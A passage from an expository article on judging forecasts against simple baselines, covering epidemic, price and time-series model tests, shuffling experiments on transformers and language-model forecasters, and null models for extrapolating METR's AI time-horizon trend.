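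A more likely explanation is that most of the models had a leading indicator. People who die of COVID-19 usually test positive weeks earlier, so today's cases help to forecast next month's deaths. Of the 24 individual models that used case data, 17 beat the baseline, while neither of the two models without case data did. Two models are weak evidence, but forecasts of cases, which have no such early signal, did badly. In September 2021 the hub dropped case forecasts beyond one week from its official ensemble because they were unreliable.

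### Ten baselines for the same forecasts

The share of models that beat a baseline depends on the choice of baseline as well as on the models. *Mind the Baseline* (2025) compared ten baseline methods using forecasts from COVID-19 and influenza hubs. For the same influenza models and forecasts, the share of models that beat the baseline ranged from 10 percent to 93 percent, according to which baseline was used.

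No baseline met all of the study's criteria for a good one. The criteria also conflicted, because baselines with well-calibrated ranges did not necessarily forecast well. A baseline's ranges can contain the outcome as often as they should and still be too wide to be useful, which makes the baseline easy to beat.

The choice also changed the order in which the models ranked, which is surprising, since dividing every model's total error by the same number cannot change their order. One way it can happen is by averaging ratios. Suppose two models forecast deaths in two states:

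| | Error in state 1 | Error in state 2 | Average ratio to baseline X | Average ratio to baseline Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 40 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Model B | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 1.13 |
| Baseline X | 20 | 20 | | |
| Baseline Y | 10 | 80 | | |

Model B ranks first against baseline X, but model A ranks first against baseline Y. Adding up the errors before dividing avoids this reversal, as does using the geometric mean of the ratios, which makes the two models tie under either baseline. Neither method fully solves the problem if some teams skip difficult weeks, because the models are then forecasting different things.

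### Influenza and the last value

The CDC has run a yearly influenza forecasting competition, FluSight, since the 2013/14 season. Hines, Mathis and colleagues reviewed ten seasons of submissions in *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (2026). No type of model was consistently the best. In the six seasons up to 2019/20, when teams forecast the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, statistical models generally did better than machine-learning models and those that simulate how infections spread. This advantage did not consistently appear in the four later seasons, when teams forecast hospital admissions. As with COVID-19, combining the forecasts worked well, and the CDC's ensemble was among the top performers every year.

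Hines and colleagues also found that teams that had taken part for more years tended to be more accurate, significantly so in four seasons. They see this as a benefit of sustained participation. Experience probably helps, but teams that forecast badly may also be more likely to drop out, which would produce the same correlation even if nobody improved.

Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026), in *SPATIALEPIBENCH*, tested whether information about neighbouring regions improves epidemic forecasts. They ran 11 models that use this information on 11 datasets, nine daily and two weekly, covering COVID-19, influenza-like illness and deaths. Each model received the latest 12 observations from every region and a map of which regions share a border. Lyu and colleagues retrained the models every eight steps and used only data from before each forecast, as a health department would have to. They compared the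 models with a forecast that repeats the last value and with two standard methods that treat each region separately.

Every method beat the last-value forecast less than half the time, at horizons from one day to four weeks. For influenza-like illness, all of them did worse than it one week ahead, and a few did slightly better four weeks ahead. Even during outbreaks, when the last-value forecast should do worst because cases are rising fast, almost no method beat it, and all but two were significantly worse. The rises that the models did forecast were far too small.

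Some features of the test favoured the last value. In at least one dataset, the daily figures are averages over the previous seven days. Tomorrow's average shares six days with today's, and that overlap alone makes the last value almost right one day ahead. Each training set also covered only 100 observations, just over three months of daily data, so it might not include the start of an outbreak. When many values are zero, win rates put models at a disadvantage, because the last value is often exactly right and a forecast of 0.2 cases counts as a loss. When Lyu and colleagues excluded zeros and outliers, many methods' errors relative to the last value fell by 10 to 25 percent. On US COVID-19 cases, the best versions then beat the last value at nearly every horizon.

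Lyu and colleagues also gave the models four kinds of help, such as the day of the week and equations for the spread of infection. Picking the best combination for each model and dataset cut the error by 9 percent on average. Most methods still forecast worse than repeating the last value, even though choosing the combination this way made their scores optimistic.

Finally, they had an AI agent spend 24 hours improving a model that used the map. The resulting model beat a forecast that repeated the last value on six of the 11 datasets. The agent had tried more than 250 ways of using the map, but removing all the spatial parts of the final model did little harm and often improved its forecasts. The gains came from better handling of each region's own history.

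These results are less at odds with the Forecast Hub's than they seem, because most hub models forecast deaths using case data, while the models here forecast each series only from its own past and its neighbours' past. Sharing a border also seems to be a poor measure of how infections travel, and Lyu and colleagues did not test richer data, such as records of people's movements.

### Prices

Long before epidemiologists, economists found that a forecast that repeats the last value is hard to beat. In 1983 Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff compared the leading economic models of exchange rates with a random walk, which makes that forecast, at horizons of one to twelve months. The random walk did at least as well, even though they gave the models the actual future values of inputs such as interest rates, which no real forecaster would have had.

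Sitaula and Opitz made a similar comparison on the S&P 500 share index. They trained linear regressions and two kinds of neural network on prices, economic indicators and trading signals from 2006 to 2021, then forecast the next day's closing level from September 2021 to July 2025. No type of model beat persistence on average. Persistence had a typical error of 53.16 index points, compared with 53.97 for the best neural network, averaged over 30 training runs, and 54.63 for the best linear model. The correlation between forecasts and outcomes was about 0.997 for all of them, so it could not separate good models from useless ones.

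Sitaula and Opitz also explain how earlier studies could have reported errors of 30 to 40 points on the same task. Some smoothed the real prices before comparing the forecasts with them, which makes prices easier to match. Many left out persistence. Others trained the same network many times and reported only its best run. In Sitaula and Opitz's own 180 runs of one type of network, at least one beat persistence with an error of 52.99, but no version of that network did so on average.

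They then averaged the forecasts of ten networks and applied the Diebold–Mariano test. The two averaged forecasts had errors of 53.90 and 53.71, with p-values of 0.18 and 0.25, so neither was significantly worse than persistence, though this does not mean that they were as good. For the first, the average difference in squared error was 79.5 and the test statistic was 1.35, which implies a standard error of about 59. With that standard error, a model would have needed an error of about 52.1, or 2 percent below persistence, to be significantly better. It would have had to explain about 4 percent of the variance in daily changes, twice the highest share reported for monthly returns in the textbook mentioned earlier. Four years of daily data are therefore too few to detect a small but real advantage.

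Forecasts of returns are usually compared with the historical average rather than the last value. Returns have almost no autocorrelation, so yesterday's return is a poor forecast of today's. Sitaula and Opitz cite a 2008 study by Welch and Goyal, which found that many proposed predictors of stock returns failed to beat the historical average on new data.

### Shuffled cross-validation

The comparison is fair only if the model's training data don't reveal the answers. In *cross-validation*, a researcher splits the data into, say, five parts, trains the model on four and tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set. Assigning cases to the parts at random makes sense when the cases are unrelated, such as patients in a medical study, but with a time series it lets the model train on data from after the period it has to forecast.

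Overlap between examples makes this worse. Suppose a model uses the past two years of monthly sales to forecast the next twelve months. The example whose inputs end in June has sales from July to the following June as its answer, and the example whose inputs end in July has August to the following July. The answers share 11 of 12 months, and the inputs are almost identical. If random assignment puts the June example in the training data and the July example in the test data, a flexible model can score well by remembering June's answer.

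Shuffled cross-validation has the opposite effect to the permutation tests described earlier, although both involve shuffling. A permutation test destroys the order of the data to measure how well a model scores without it. Shuffled cross-validation keeps each example intact but puts information about the test answers into the training data. The same leak in Harris's simulations made neurons appear to predict an unrelated variable every time the test trials were chosen at random.

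Hassanat and Altarawneh tested shuffled cross-validation on five simulated random walks, for which no model can beat repeating the last value except by luck. For each walk, they used shuffled cross-validation to pick the best of several machine-learning models, then tested that model on later data. All five picks did worse there than the last value, which was not a candidate. In a second comparison, they included the last value and scored every candidate only on data that came after its training data. The last value won four times out of five.

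On 15 real series, shuffled cross-validation underestimated errors by 19 percent on average. Scores from a held-out final period were right on average but just as variable, and the difference in bias between the two methods was not statistically significant (p = 0.1). More usefully, models chosen using the time-ordered comparison had errors 14 percent lower on later data.

Hassanat and Altarawneh acknowledge that shuffling can be valid for models that forecast a series only from its own past values and leave errors with no autocorrelation. A researcher would have to check that condition before shuffling, but wouldn't need to when testing on later data.

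### Choosing the rival in advance

A research team that chooses among ten baselines after seeing the results can exaggerate its model's skill by picking a weak one. Picking the baseline that did best on the test data is likely to understate the model's skill, because the best of ten probably benefited from luck. Before comparing any baseline with the model, the team should therefore use only earlier data to choose one that is strong for the series in question.

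*Report the Floor* (Manokhin, 2026) proposes a simple way to choose a baseline for each forecast horizon. The forecaster uses the training data to measure the median error of two rules, one that repeats the last value and one that repeats the value from one season before the outcome. The rule with the smaller error becomes the baseline for that horizon. Suppose electricity demand typically changes by 2 percent in an hour and 30 percent in twelve hours, but differs by only 5 percent from the same hour on the previous day. The last value is then the baseline for forecasts one hour ahead, and the value from the same hour on the previous day is the baseline for forecasts twelve hours ahead.

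Manokhin's tests show why the forecast horizon matters. One rule uses the last observed value as its forecast, with a range wide enough to have covered about 95 percent of past one-step changes. Manokhin compared it with 19 other methods, some of them trained, on one-step-ahead forecasts of 2,217 real series.

- It beat a method that Manokhin had published earlier on 71 percent of the series.
- It was about level with two of the simpler trained methods.
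- It lost to methods that adjust their ranges as conditions change, the best of which won on 76 percent of the series.

The same rule came last on six datasets with strong cycles and horizons of 24 or 30 steps. Its range stays the same width at every horizon, whereas the Forecast Hub's baseline adds up more changes for each further week, so its range widens.

Even there, the simple rules gave more reliable uncertainty ranges than a trained neural network. The network's 95 percent ranges contained the true value only 66 percent of the time, compared with 84 to 85 percent for the rules. Comparing only the central forecasts would not have shown this difference, so the baseline needs a range whenever the model's forecasts have one.

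## Scrambling the inputs of a trained model

Beating a strong baseline shows that a model has skill, but not which features of the history the skill came from. To check whether a model uses the order of past values, a researcher can keep the trained model fixed, reorder the history it receives, and measure how much its error rises. If the error hardly rises, researchers usually conclude that the model does not use the order.

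Suppose a shop sold 10, 12, 14 and 16 units in the past four weeks and sells 18 in the fifth. A trend rule, which adds the average weekly rise to the last value, forecasts 18, and a rule that averages the four weeks forecasts 13. If the researcher scrambles the history to 14, 10, 16 and 12, the trend rule forecasts 11.3, so its error rises from 0 to 6.7. The average rule still forecasts 13, with an error of 5. The test correctly shows that the trend rule depends on order, though the trend rule was also more accurate on the real history.

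For a linear model, which multiplies each past value by a fixed weight and adds up the results, an exact formula gives the effect. Over all possible orders of the history, the variance of the forecast is

variance = Σ(w − w̄)² × Σ(x − x̄)² ÷ (L − 1)

Here w stands for the weights, x for the past values and L for the number of past values, and the bars mark averages. The trend rule has weights of −1/3, 0, 0 and 4/3, so the variance is 1.64 × 20 ÷ 3, or 10.9, and a typical scrambled forecast is 3.3 units from 13. The average rule's weights are all 1/4, so its variance is zero. The variance also depends on the spread of the past values, so scrambling would barely have changed the trend rule's forecast if sales had been nearly constant.

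### Shuffled training and random weights

Researchers run several similar experiments to answer different questions. The last one in the table concerns a network's weights, which are the numbers adjusted during training. *Pretraining* is an earlier round of training on a large, general dataset.

| What the researcher changes | What a higher error suggests |
|---|---|
| The order of the history given to a finished model | The forecasts depend on the order, or the model copes badly with unfamiliar inputs |
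| The order of the training data only | Models of this type learn something from the order that they need on real histories |
| The order of the histories in both training and testing | The order holds information that this type of model can use |
| The pretrained weights, which random ones replace | Pretraining contributed something |

Unlike a permutation test, none of these requires exchangeable data, because the aim is to measure a change in error, not to calculate a p-value.

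### Transformers in 2022

The best-known scrambling experiment concerned *transformers*, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Self-attention, a transformer's central step, ignores the order of its inputs, so designers add codes that mark each input's position. In *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (2022), Zeng, Chen and colleagues doubted that these codes were enough for time series. They compared five transformers with very simple linear models on nine datasets, and the linear models were more accurate on all nine, often with errors 20 to 50 percent lower.

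They then shuffled the input histories of three of the transformers and a linear model. The two datasets were daily exchange rates for eight countries and ETTh1, which has hourly oil and load readings from power-grid equipment. The table gives the mean squared errors, on a standardised scale, for forecasts of the next 96 days or hours.

| | Exchange rates, real order | Exchange rates, shuffled | ETTh1, real order | ETTh1, shuffled |
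|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.080 | 0.133 | 0.395 | 0.824 |
| FEDformer | 0.161 | 0.160 | 0.376 | 0.753 |
| Autoformer | 0.152 | 0.158 | 0.455 | 0.838 |
| Informer | 0.952 | 1.004 | 0.974 | 0.971 |

Averaged over four horizons, from 96 to 720 steps, shuffling raised the linear model's error by 27 percent on exchange rates and 81 percent on ETTh1. For FEDformer and Autoformer, the rises were about zero on exchange rates, but 73 and 57 percent on ETTh1. Informer's error rose by about 2 percent on exchange rates and not at all on ETTh1. (The article's summary row gives these two averages the other way round, which does not match the errors above it.)

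On exchange rates, the transformers would have forecast much better if they had identified the latest value in the history. Repeating that value gave an error of 0.081 at 96 days, about half of FEDformer's. The transformers had weaknesses besides ignoring order, since at every horizon the linear model had a lower error on shuffled histories than FEDformer and Autoformer had on real ones.

Zeng and colleagues concluded that existing transformers do not preserve temporal order well. The ETTh1 results support this for Informer but hardly for FEDformer. In this experiment, FEDformer was more accurate than the linear model at all four horizons and nearly as sensitive to shuffling. Zeng and colleagues attribute the sensitivity of FEDformer and Autoformer to their components for handling trends and cycles.

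They also tried swapping the first and second halves of each history. This raised the linear model's error by 47 percent on exchange rates, more than a full shuffle did, but by only 5 percent on ETTh1. The increase on ETTh1 was probably small because of the daily cycle. The histories were 96 or 336 hours long, so the swap moved every value by a whole number of days and kept it at the right time of day. With exchange rates, the swap put older values in the positions that held the newest ones during training.

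*A Comprehensive Survey of Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (2024) reports that researchers took the result as a sign that they were not using transformers properly for time series, since transformers still did very well with long texts. One remedy was *patching*, which feeds the network short segments of the series instead of single time points.

### Language models as forecasters in 2024

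Other researchers built forecasters around language models pretrained on text, hoping that skill with sequences of words would carry over to sequences of numbers. Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, tested three such systems: Time-LLM, OneFitsAll and CALF. They made three versions of each. In one they removed the language model, and in the other two they replaced it with a small untrained layer or block, which they trained with the rest of the system.

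Across 13 datasets and two error measures, at least one altered version beat Time-LLM in all 26 comparisons, CALF in 22 and OneFitsAll in 19. These counts overstate the altered versions' advantage because each original system faced three of them. If all four versions were equally good, at least one altered version would beat the original in about 19.5 of 26 comparisons. The OneFitsAll result is therefore consistent with the language model making no difference, and only the other two results suggest that it did harm. Time-LLM took 3,003 minutes to train on weather data with its language model and about 2 minutes without it.

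Tan and colleagues then shuffled the input histories. The table shows how much this raised each system's errors, with and without its language model.

| Dataset | Time-LLM, with | Time-LLM, without | OneFitsAll, with | OneFitsAll, without | CALF, with | CALF, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | +212% | +221% | +238% | +250% | +235% | +240% |
| ETTh1, 96 hours | +52% | +56% | +62% | +59% | +51% | +56% |
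| Influenza-like illness, 24 weeks | +99% | +77% | +86% | +69% | +113% | +118% |

All the systems depended heavily on the order of the history, but the language model did not consistently increase that dependence. Time-LLM's larger rise on the illness data is weak evidence that it did, because the pattern reversed at 48 weeks, where the rise was 52 percent with the language model and 74 percent without it.

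In a separate experiment, Tan and colleagues tested whether CALF benefited from pretraining by comparing versions with pretrained and random weights, each with and without further training on the time series. Across eight datasets and two error measures, the version trained from random weights was best in 8 of 16 comparisons. The pretrained version was best in 3 with further training and in 5 without it. The version with fixed random weights was never best, but it was rarely far behind. On electricity use, its squared error was 0.178, against 0.176 for the original CALF. The layers around the language model, which were still trained normally, seem to account for most of CALF's accuracy.

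### The evidence in 2026

*The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, August 2026) reviews 186 papers on whether language models can replace specialised models for nine kinds of data. Rezaee regards the experiments by Tan and colleagues as decisive for the three systems they tested, and leaves open whether the result extends to other forecasters built on language models. But Rezaee also writes that shuffling "barely changes predictions", which cannot be right, because shuffling more than tripled the errors on electricity use. The mistake may come from the introduction to the 2024 article, which reports no appreciable change in performance after shuffling. The case against the language models does not depend on this claim about shuffling, because it rests on what happened when Tan and colleagues removed them.

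Two other studies from 2026 shuffled training data. In *Which Histories Matter for Time Series Forecasting?*, Choi, Park and Cho (2026) studied a method that finds past stretches of a series resembling the present one and looks at what followed them. They trained a model to rank those stretches by how closely what followed them matched the real outcome. As a control, they trained the same model with the real outcomes shifted among the training examples, so that it learned from the wrong outcomes. The table gives the squared distance between what followed the chosen stretches and the real outcome, 24 steps ahead.

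| | Electricity use | Exchange rates | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by correlation with the present | 0.414 | 0.059 | 0.396 |
| Model trained on real outcomes | 0.336 | 0.047 | 0.357 |
| Model trained on shifted outcomes | 0.438 | 0.044 | 0.315 |
| Fixed ranking that ignores the present | 0.347 | 0.025 | 0.138 |

For electricity use, the shifted outcomes made the model worse than a simple correlation. For exchange rates and weather, they did no harm, and a fixed ranking easily beat both models. In these series, some past stretches are good matches for almost any situation, probably because little changed after them. Always choosing them comes close to a persistence forecast.

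Wieczorek, Kober-Czerny and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-informed time-series forecasting of perovskite photoluminescence stability*, forecast how the light emitted by perovskites, a family of semiconductors, changes as heat and light age them. When they shuffled the time axis of the training data but tested on the original data, the error rose. They concluded that the model needs information about change over time. This is right, but the model may need very little of it. In shuffled data, the last value in a history is no closer to the target than any other, so the model cannot learn to rely on recent values. The error on real data would rise even if the order were useful only for identifying the most recent values. The paper's comparison with persistence is more informative. The model was no better than persistence at short horizons but clearly better at longer ones, so it had learned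 to do more than repeat the last value.

*Random Initialization as a Baseline for Time Series Foundation Models* (Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim, October 2026) extended the random-weight control to seven pretrained models, comparing each with five copies that had the same design but random weights. Pretraining raised the average accuracy of all seven, by 1.4 to 5.2 percentage points, and the average gain over 183 comparisons was 2.6 points. This pooled gain was highly significant, but after a correction for multiple tests, only NuTime's individual gain was significant. Three methods designed for time series, which need no pretraining, had higher average accuracy than any of the pretrained models on the 24 datasets that all the methods could handle.

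These tasks were all classification, such as assigning a recording to one of several categories, so the results do not show how much pretraining helps forecasting. A random-weight control alone also provides no information about order, because a network with random weights can still respond strongly to the order of its inputs.

### When a small rise in error misleads

If scrambling the inputs hardly raises a model's error, the reason may be that the order of the series holds no useful information. When values vary independently around a stable average, the best forecast is that average, and scrambling will not change the error of the best possible model.

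The horizon can also hide a model's dependence on order. Suppose a series is a random walk without drift whose steps have a variance of 1, and a model repeats the last of 96 values. Its mean squared error over the next 96 steps is 48.5. Scrambling puts a randomly chosen value last, which is on average 47.5 steps out of date, so the error rises to 96, or by 98 percent. Over the next 720 steps, the error rises from 360.5 to 408, or by only 13 percent, although the model depends on the last value just as much. The linear model of Zeng and colleagues showed a similar pattern on exchange rates:

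| Horizon (days) | 96 | 192 | 336 | 720 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the linear model's error | 66% | 28% | 12% | 2% |

The transformers' insensitivity is therefore good evidence of a fault at 96 days and almost none at 720.

When scrambling the inputs barely changes a trained model's accuracy, the researcher can use a second model that is able to use order as a control. The researcher fits a simple model, such as a linear regression, once to the real histories and once to scrambled ones, then tests each version on new data prepared the same way. If the version fitted to real histories is more accurate, the order contains usable information that the original model is failing to use. If the two versions are equally accurate, the order may contain no useful information, or the simple model may be too simple to find it.

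Artificial series with known answers can then help. *Foundations without Fundamentals* (Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes 28 kinds of artificial series for testing forecasters. Nine are independent noise, for which the best forecast is the mean or median, and others are straight lines or regular waves, for which the order is essential. The series were not scrambled in that study, but they would suit this test. Scrambling should greatly raise a good model's error on a straight line and barely affect it on noise. If a model's error on the line does not rise, the model cannot use order even in the easiest case. If the error rises on the line but scrambling a real series has no effect, the model has probably found no useful order in the real series.

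### When a large rise in error misleads

A large rise in error may only mean that scrambled histories are unlike anything in the training data. Suppose a model forecasts hourly electricity use as the average of the history plus 5 × (average size of the hourly changes − 1). If that average size was always 1 in the training data, the second term was always zero. Scrambling places night-time values next to daytime ones, which might raise the average change to 4. The forecast is then 15 units too high, although the order of the values never helped the model.

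To rule this out, a researcher can train a second copy of the model on scrambled histories paired with the correct outcomes, then test it on scrambled histories. If this copy is as accurate as the original is on real histories, the order didn't help this type of model, and the rise came from unfamiliar inputs. If it is clearly worse, the gap measures how much the order helped. Neither Zeng and colleagues nor Tan and colleagues specify whether they retrained their models on the shuffled inputs. If they did, their figures already include this control, but if they did not, unfamiliar inputs could account for part of the rises. Tan and colleagues also compared versions with and without a language model, but this helps only partly, because unfamiliar inputs might affect the two versions differently.

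Another option, which takes less compute, is to alter the history but keep it realistic, either by using surrogate series that preserve the autocorrelation or by using real histories from an earlier period. Zeng and colleagues used earlier histories to test FEDformer and Autoformer, giving them either the latest 96 hours or the 96 hours before those to forecast the same 720 hours. On electricity use, the older history raised FEDformer's error from 0.251 to 0.265 and Autoformer's from 0.255 to 0.287. On road traffic, FEDformer's error rose from 0.631 to 0.645 and Autoformer's barely changed. At this horizon, the two models gained little from having the most recent four days. Both histories contain complete daily cycles in their proper order, so the result does not conflict with the large rises in error that Tan and colleagues found when they shuffled the hours.

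## Extrapolating a record-setting trend

The tests so far have relied on many similar cases. Penner and colleagues could redistribute papers among 200 physicists, and the Forecast Hub could score a model in dozens of states. A forecaster who extends a single curve has only one history, often with a few dozen points. In many such curves, each point is a record, the best score any system had reached by that time. Forecasts of AI progress often extend curves of this kind, and the best-known one comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

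### Records that rise when nothing improves

Like the running totals discussed earlier, a record never falls. Suppose each new system's score is an independent draw from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that later systems are no better on average than earlier ones. The expected record is 0 after one system, 1.54 after ten and 2.51 after 100. A straight line fitted to the expected records after each of the first ten systems has an R² of 0.85.

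When scores have no trend, each of the first i systems is equally likely to be the best of them, so the newest sets a record with probability 1/i. The record therefore tends to rise more slowly with each added system, but it can still rise in a straight line over time if systems arrive faster and faster. Suppose the scores follow an exponential distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The expected record after n systems is then 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, or roughly ln n + 0.58. If the total number of systems doubles every year, the expected record rises by about ln 2, or 0.69, every year, even though the typical system never improves.

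A good straight-line fit to a record is therefore weak evidence of progress, and weaker evidence that the line will continue.

### Three null models for one curve

The first null model assumes no trend at all:

1. Measure how much the scores of systems released at about the same time differ.
2. Draw a score for every system from one distribution with that spread, whatever its release date.
3. Go through the systems in order of release and note the best score so far after each one.
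4. Fit a trend line to these records. Repeat many times and count how often the slope is at least as steep as the real one.

Step 1 matters because the spread over the whole period already includes the trend. Using it would make a steep slope look ordinary.

The second null shuffles release dates, so nobody has to choose a distribution:

1. Keep each system's real score, but reassign the release dates among the systems at random.
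2. Put the systems in their new order and recompute the record.
3. Count how many systems set a record. Repeat many times and compare the counts with the real one.

Suppose five systems scored 1, 3, 2, 5 and 8, in that order. The record after each system is 1, 3, 3, 5 and 8, so four of the systems set a new record. One shuffle might give 5, 1, 8, 2, 3, in which only two systems set a record. Four or more systems set a record in 11 of the 120 possible orders, so p is 0.09. The final record can't serve as the test statistic, because it is 8 in every shuffle. The researcher must also shuffle the systems and not the records, because shuffled records could fall from one system to the next, which a real record can't do.

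Both of these nulls fail as soon as systems improve. The third, a random walk with drift, keeps the improvement and removes any other pattern, such as acceleration:

1. Read off the record at equal intervals, such as the end of each quarter, taking logarithms if it grows by percentages.
2. Build artificial curves from this one history's rises, as in the random-increment null.
3. Fit the forecasting method to the first part of each curve, real and artificial, and forecast the rest.

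This null suits forecasters best, because they usually agree that the curve has been rising and disagree about what it will do next.

### The error of a drift forecast

For a random walk with drift, the size of a typical forecast error follows from a short calculation. Let the rises be independent, with mean μ and variance σ², and suppose the forecaster has seen n of them. The forecast for k steps ahead is the last value plus k times the average observed rise. It can miss for two reasons:

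- The next k rises will not equal their average. Their sum has a variance of kσ².
- The forecaster has to estimate μ. The average of n rises has a variance of σ²/n, and multiplying it by k multiplies its variance by k², which gives k²σ²/n.

The future rises are independent of the past ones, so the variances add:

forecast error variance = σ²(k + k²/n)

With 12 observed rises and a forecast 6 steps ahead, the forecast error variance is σ²(6 + 36/12), or 9σ², so the standard deviation is 3σ. Treating the estimated drift as exact would give σ√6, or about 2.45σ. The second term, which comes from estimating the drift, grows faster with the horizon and equals the first when the horizon is as long as the history. Beyond that point, most of the variance comes from not knowing the drift.

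### Why a trend line looks too certain

Many forecasters fit an ordinary least-squares line instead and use its standard error, which assumes each point deviates from the line independently of its neighbours. In a random walk, a chance rise raises every later point, so neighbouring points tend to fall on the same side of the line, and 13 points hold far less information than 13 independent ones.

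The table compares the regression's average estimates with the actual results when the data are a random walk with drift. Both are for the same 13 points (12 rises) and a forecast 6 steps ahead.

| | Standard deviation reported by the regression | Actual standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of the line | 0.07σ | 0.31σ |
| Forecast error | 1.37σ | 3.36σ |

A range that should contain the outcome 95 percent of the time would contain it only about 60 percent of the time. With a longer history, the reported standard deviation of the slope understates the true one by a larger factor. With 50 points, the true standard deviation is more than eight times the reported one.

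The line also does slightly worse than the drift forecast (3.36σ against 3σ), because it doesn't start from the latest value. But if the true path is straight and the points deviate from it only because of independent measurement errors, the regression's assumptions hold and the line forecasts better. Real capability curves probably contain both kinds of error, since a new training method changes all later systems while a badly measured score affects only one.

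### METR's time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the 50 percent *time horizon*, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. Length is measured by how long a human expert needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR times skilled professionals on the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs each AI model six times on every task and fits a curve for how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50 percent. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and can be scored automatically.

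The horizon has grown roughly exponentially. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that it had doubled every 196 days over the whole period and every 131 days since 2023. The estimate since 2023 had been 165 days on an earlier set of tasks, so changing the tasks raised the estimated growth from about 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold a year. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists recent horizons of about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, 5.9 for GPT-5.2, 12.0 for Claude Opus 4.6, and at least 16 for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR added the last result in May 2026 and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

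In November, METR replaced that set with the one in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. The models were weaker at work that needed judgment. When they designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, the staff found none of them useful.

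Poleg's *The Task Horizon* plots the record as a running maximum over 26 models. The highest of several noisy measurements tends to be too high. METR (2026) puts the usual error bars at about a factor of two in each direction, which implies a standard deviation of about half a doubling. If METR measured ten equally capable models with independent errors of that size, the record would on average be 0.77 doublings too high, or 1.7 times the true horizon. METR's errors are correlated between models, which shrinks this bias. But the errors have grown as the tasks became too easy for newer models, and growing errors would make the record look steeper than it is.

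### Running the nulls on METR's trend

None of the re-analyses described here seems to have tested the trend against shuffled dates or a random walk, so the following is a proposal with rough figures.

The shuffled-date null is easy to run because, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, release dates play no part in estimating the horizons, so reassigning them leaves every horizon unchanged. METR has measured seven models released since late November 2025, and at least four of them set a record. If they are the last seven of 26 models, a random order would produce an average of 0.3 records in those positions, and four or more in only about one of every 9,000 shuffles. This overstates the evidence against the null, because the stretch was chosen after the fact and METR tends to test the strongest models. Even so, the null clearly fails,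 but rejecting it shows only that AI has improved since 2019, which nobody doubts.

A random walk with drift is a stronger baseline. This example assumes 12 quarters of data from 2023 to 2025, a doubling time of 131 days (0.70 doublings a quarter) and, as a round guess, a σ of half a doubling. The forecast for spring 2027, six quarters after Claude Opus 4.5, is 4.9 hours plus 4.2 doublings, or about 90 hours. The drift formula gives a standard deviation of 1.5 doublings, so the horizon has about a two in three chance of falling between 31 and 250 hours. An ordinary trend line would give a range of only 55 to 140 hours around the same forecast.

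The same null model can test whether progress sped up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) estimated doubling times of about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, or 2.0 and 2.7 doublings a year. If σ is half a doubling a quarter, the difference between two years' growth has a standard deviation of 1.4 doublings, twice the observed difference of 0.7. Even with a σ of 0.2, the observed difference would be only 1.3 standard deviations. A random walk with a constant average growth rate could therefore easily have produced the apparent speed-up in the data available then.

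For a full test, a researcher would find the record in each quarter. At each past date, using only the data up to then, they would forecast the record several quarters later by four methods: the last record, the last record plus the average rise (the drift forecast), a trend line, and an accelerating curve. They would then repeat the test on artificial series with constant drift. If the accelerating curve beat the drift forecast by as much on many of those series, its success on the real data would not be evidence of acceleration.

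Such a test assumes that equal steps on the vertical scale are comparable. Nguyen and Fithian found that task difficulty for AI barely rises between human times of 2 and 30 minutes, so a jump from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. Doublings within that range were therefore easier than later ones and don't belong in the same pool. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth itself.

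Errors in the human times matter less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied how the analysis treats them and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, although a systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. This makes sense because multiplying every horizon by the same number doesn't change how much their logarithms rise. One untested possibility is that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could alter the doubling time.

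### Curves that fit the past equally well

METR fits an exponential because it found that linear and hyperbolic curves fit its data up to March 2025 much worse. It rejected a logistic curve, which eventually levels off, because it saw no sign of slowing and because small changes in the early data can greatly change the estimated ceiling.

Other shapes are harder to rule out. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reports that four of them, including exponential, accelerating and saturating growth, fit the data equally well but give very different forecasts. The 95 percent range for when the horizon reaches 125 years runs from June 2031 to October 2033 if growth is exponential, and from July 2028 to March 2032 if the logarithm of the horizon is quadratic in time.

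The choice of shape dominated the timeline model behind *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress. In its simpler version, the model extended METR's horizon until it reached the level of a "superhuman coder", an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and as cheaply as a person. The physicist who writes as titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, examined the code. The developers gave about 40 percent of the probability to a curve on which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. Starting from a horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling of 4.5 months, n doublings take

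4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1 months

However large n becomes, this never exceeds 45 months, so the horizon reaches infinity within four years wherever it starts.

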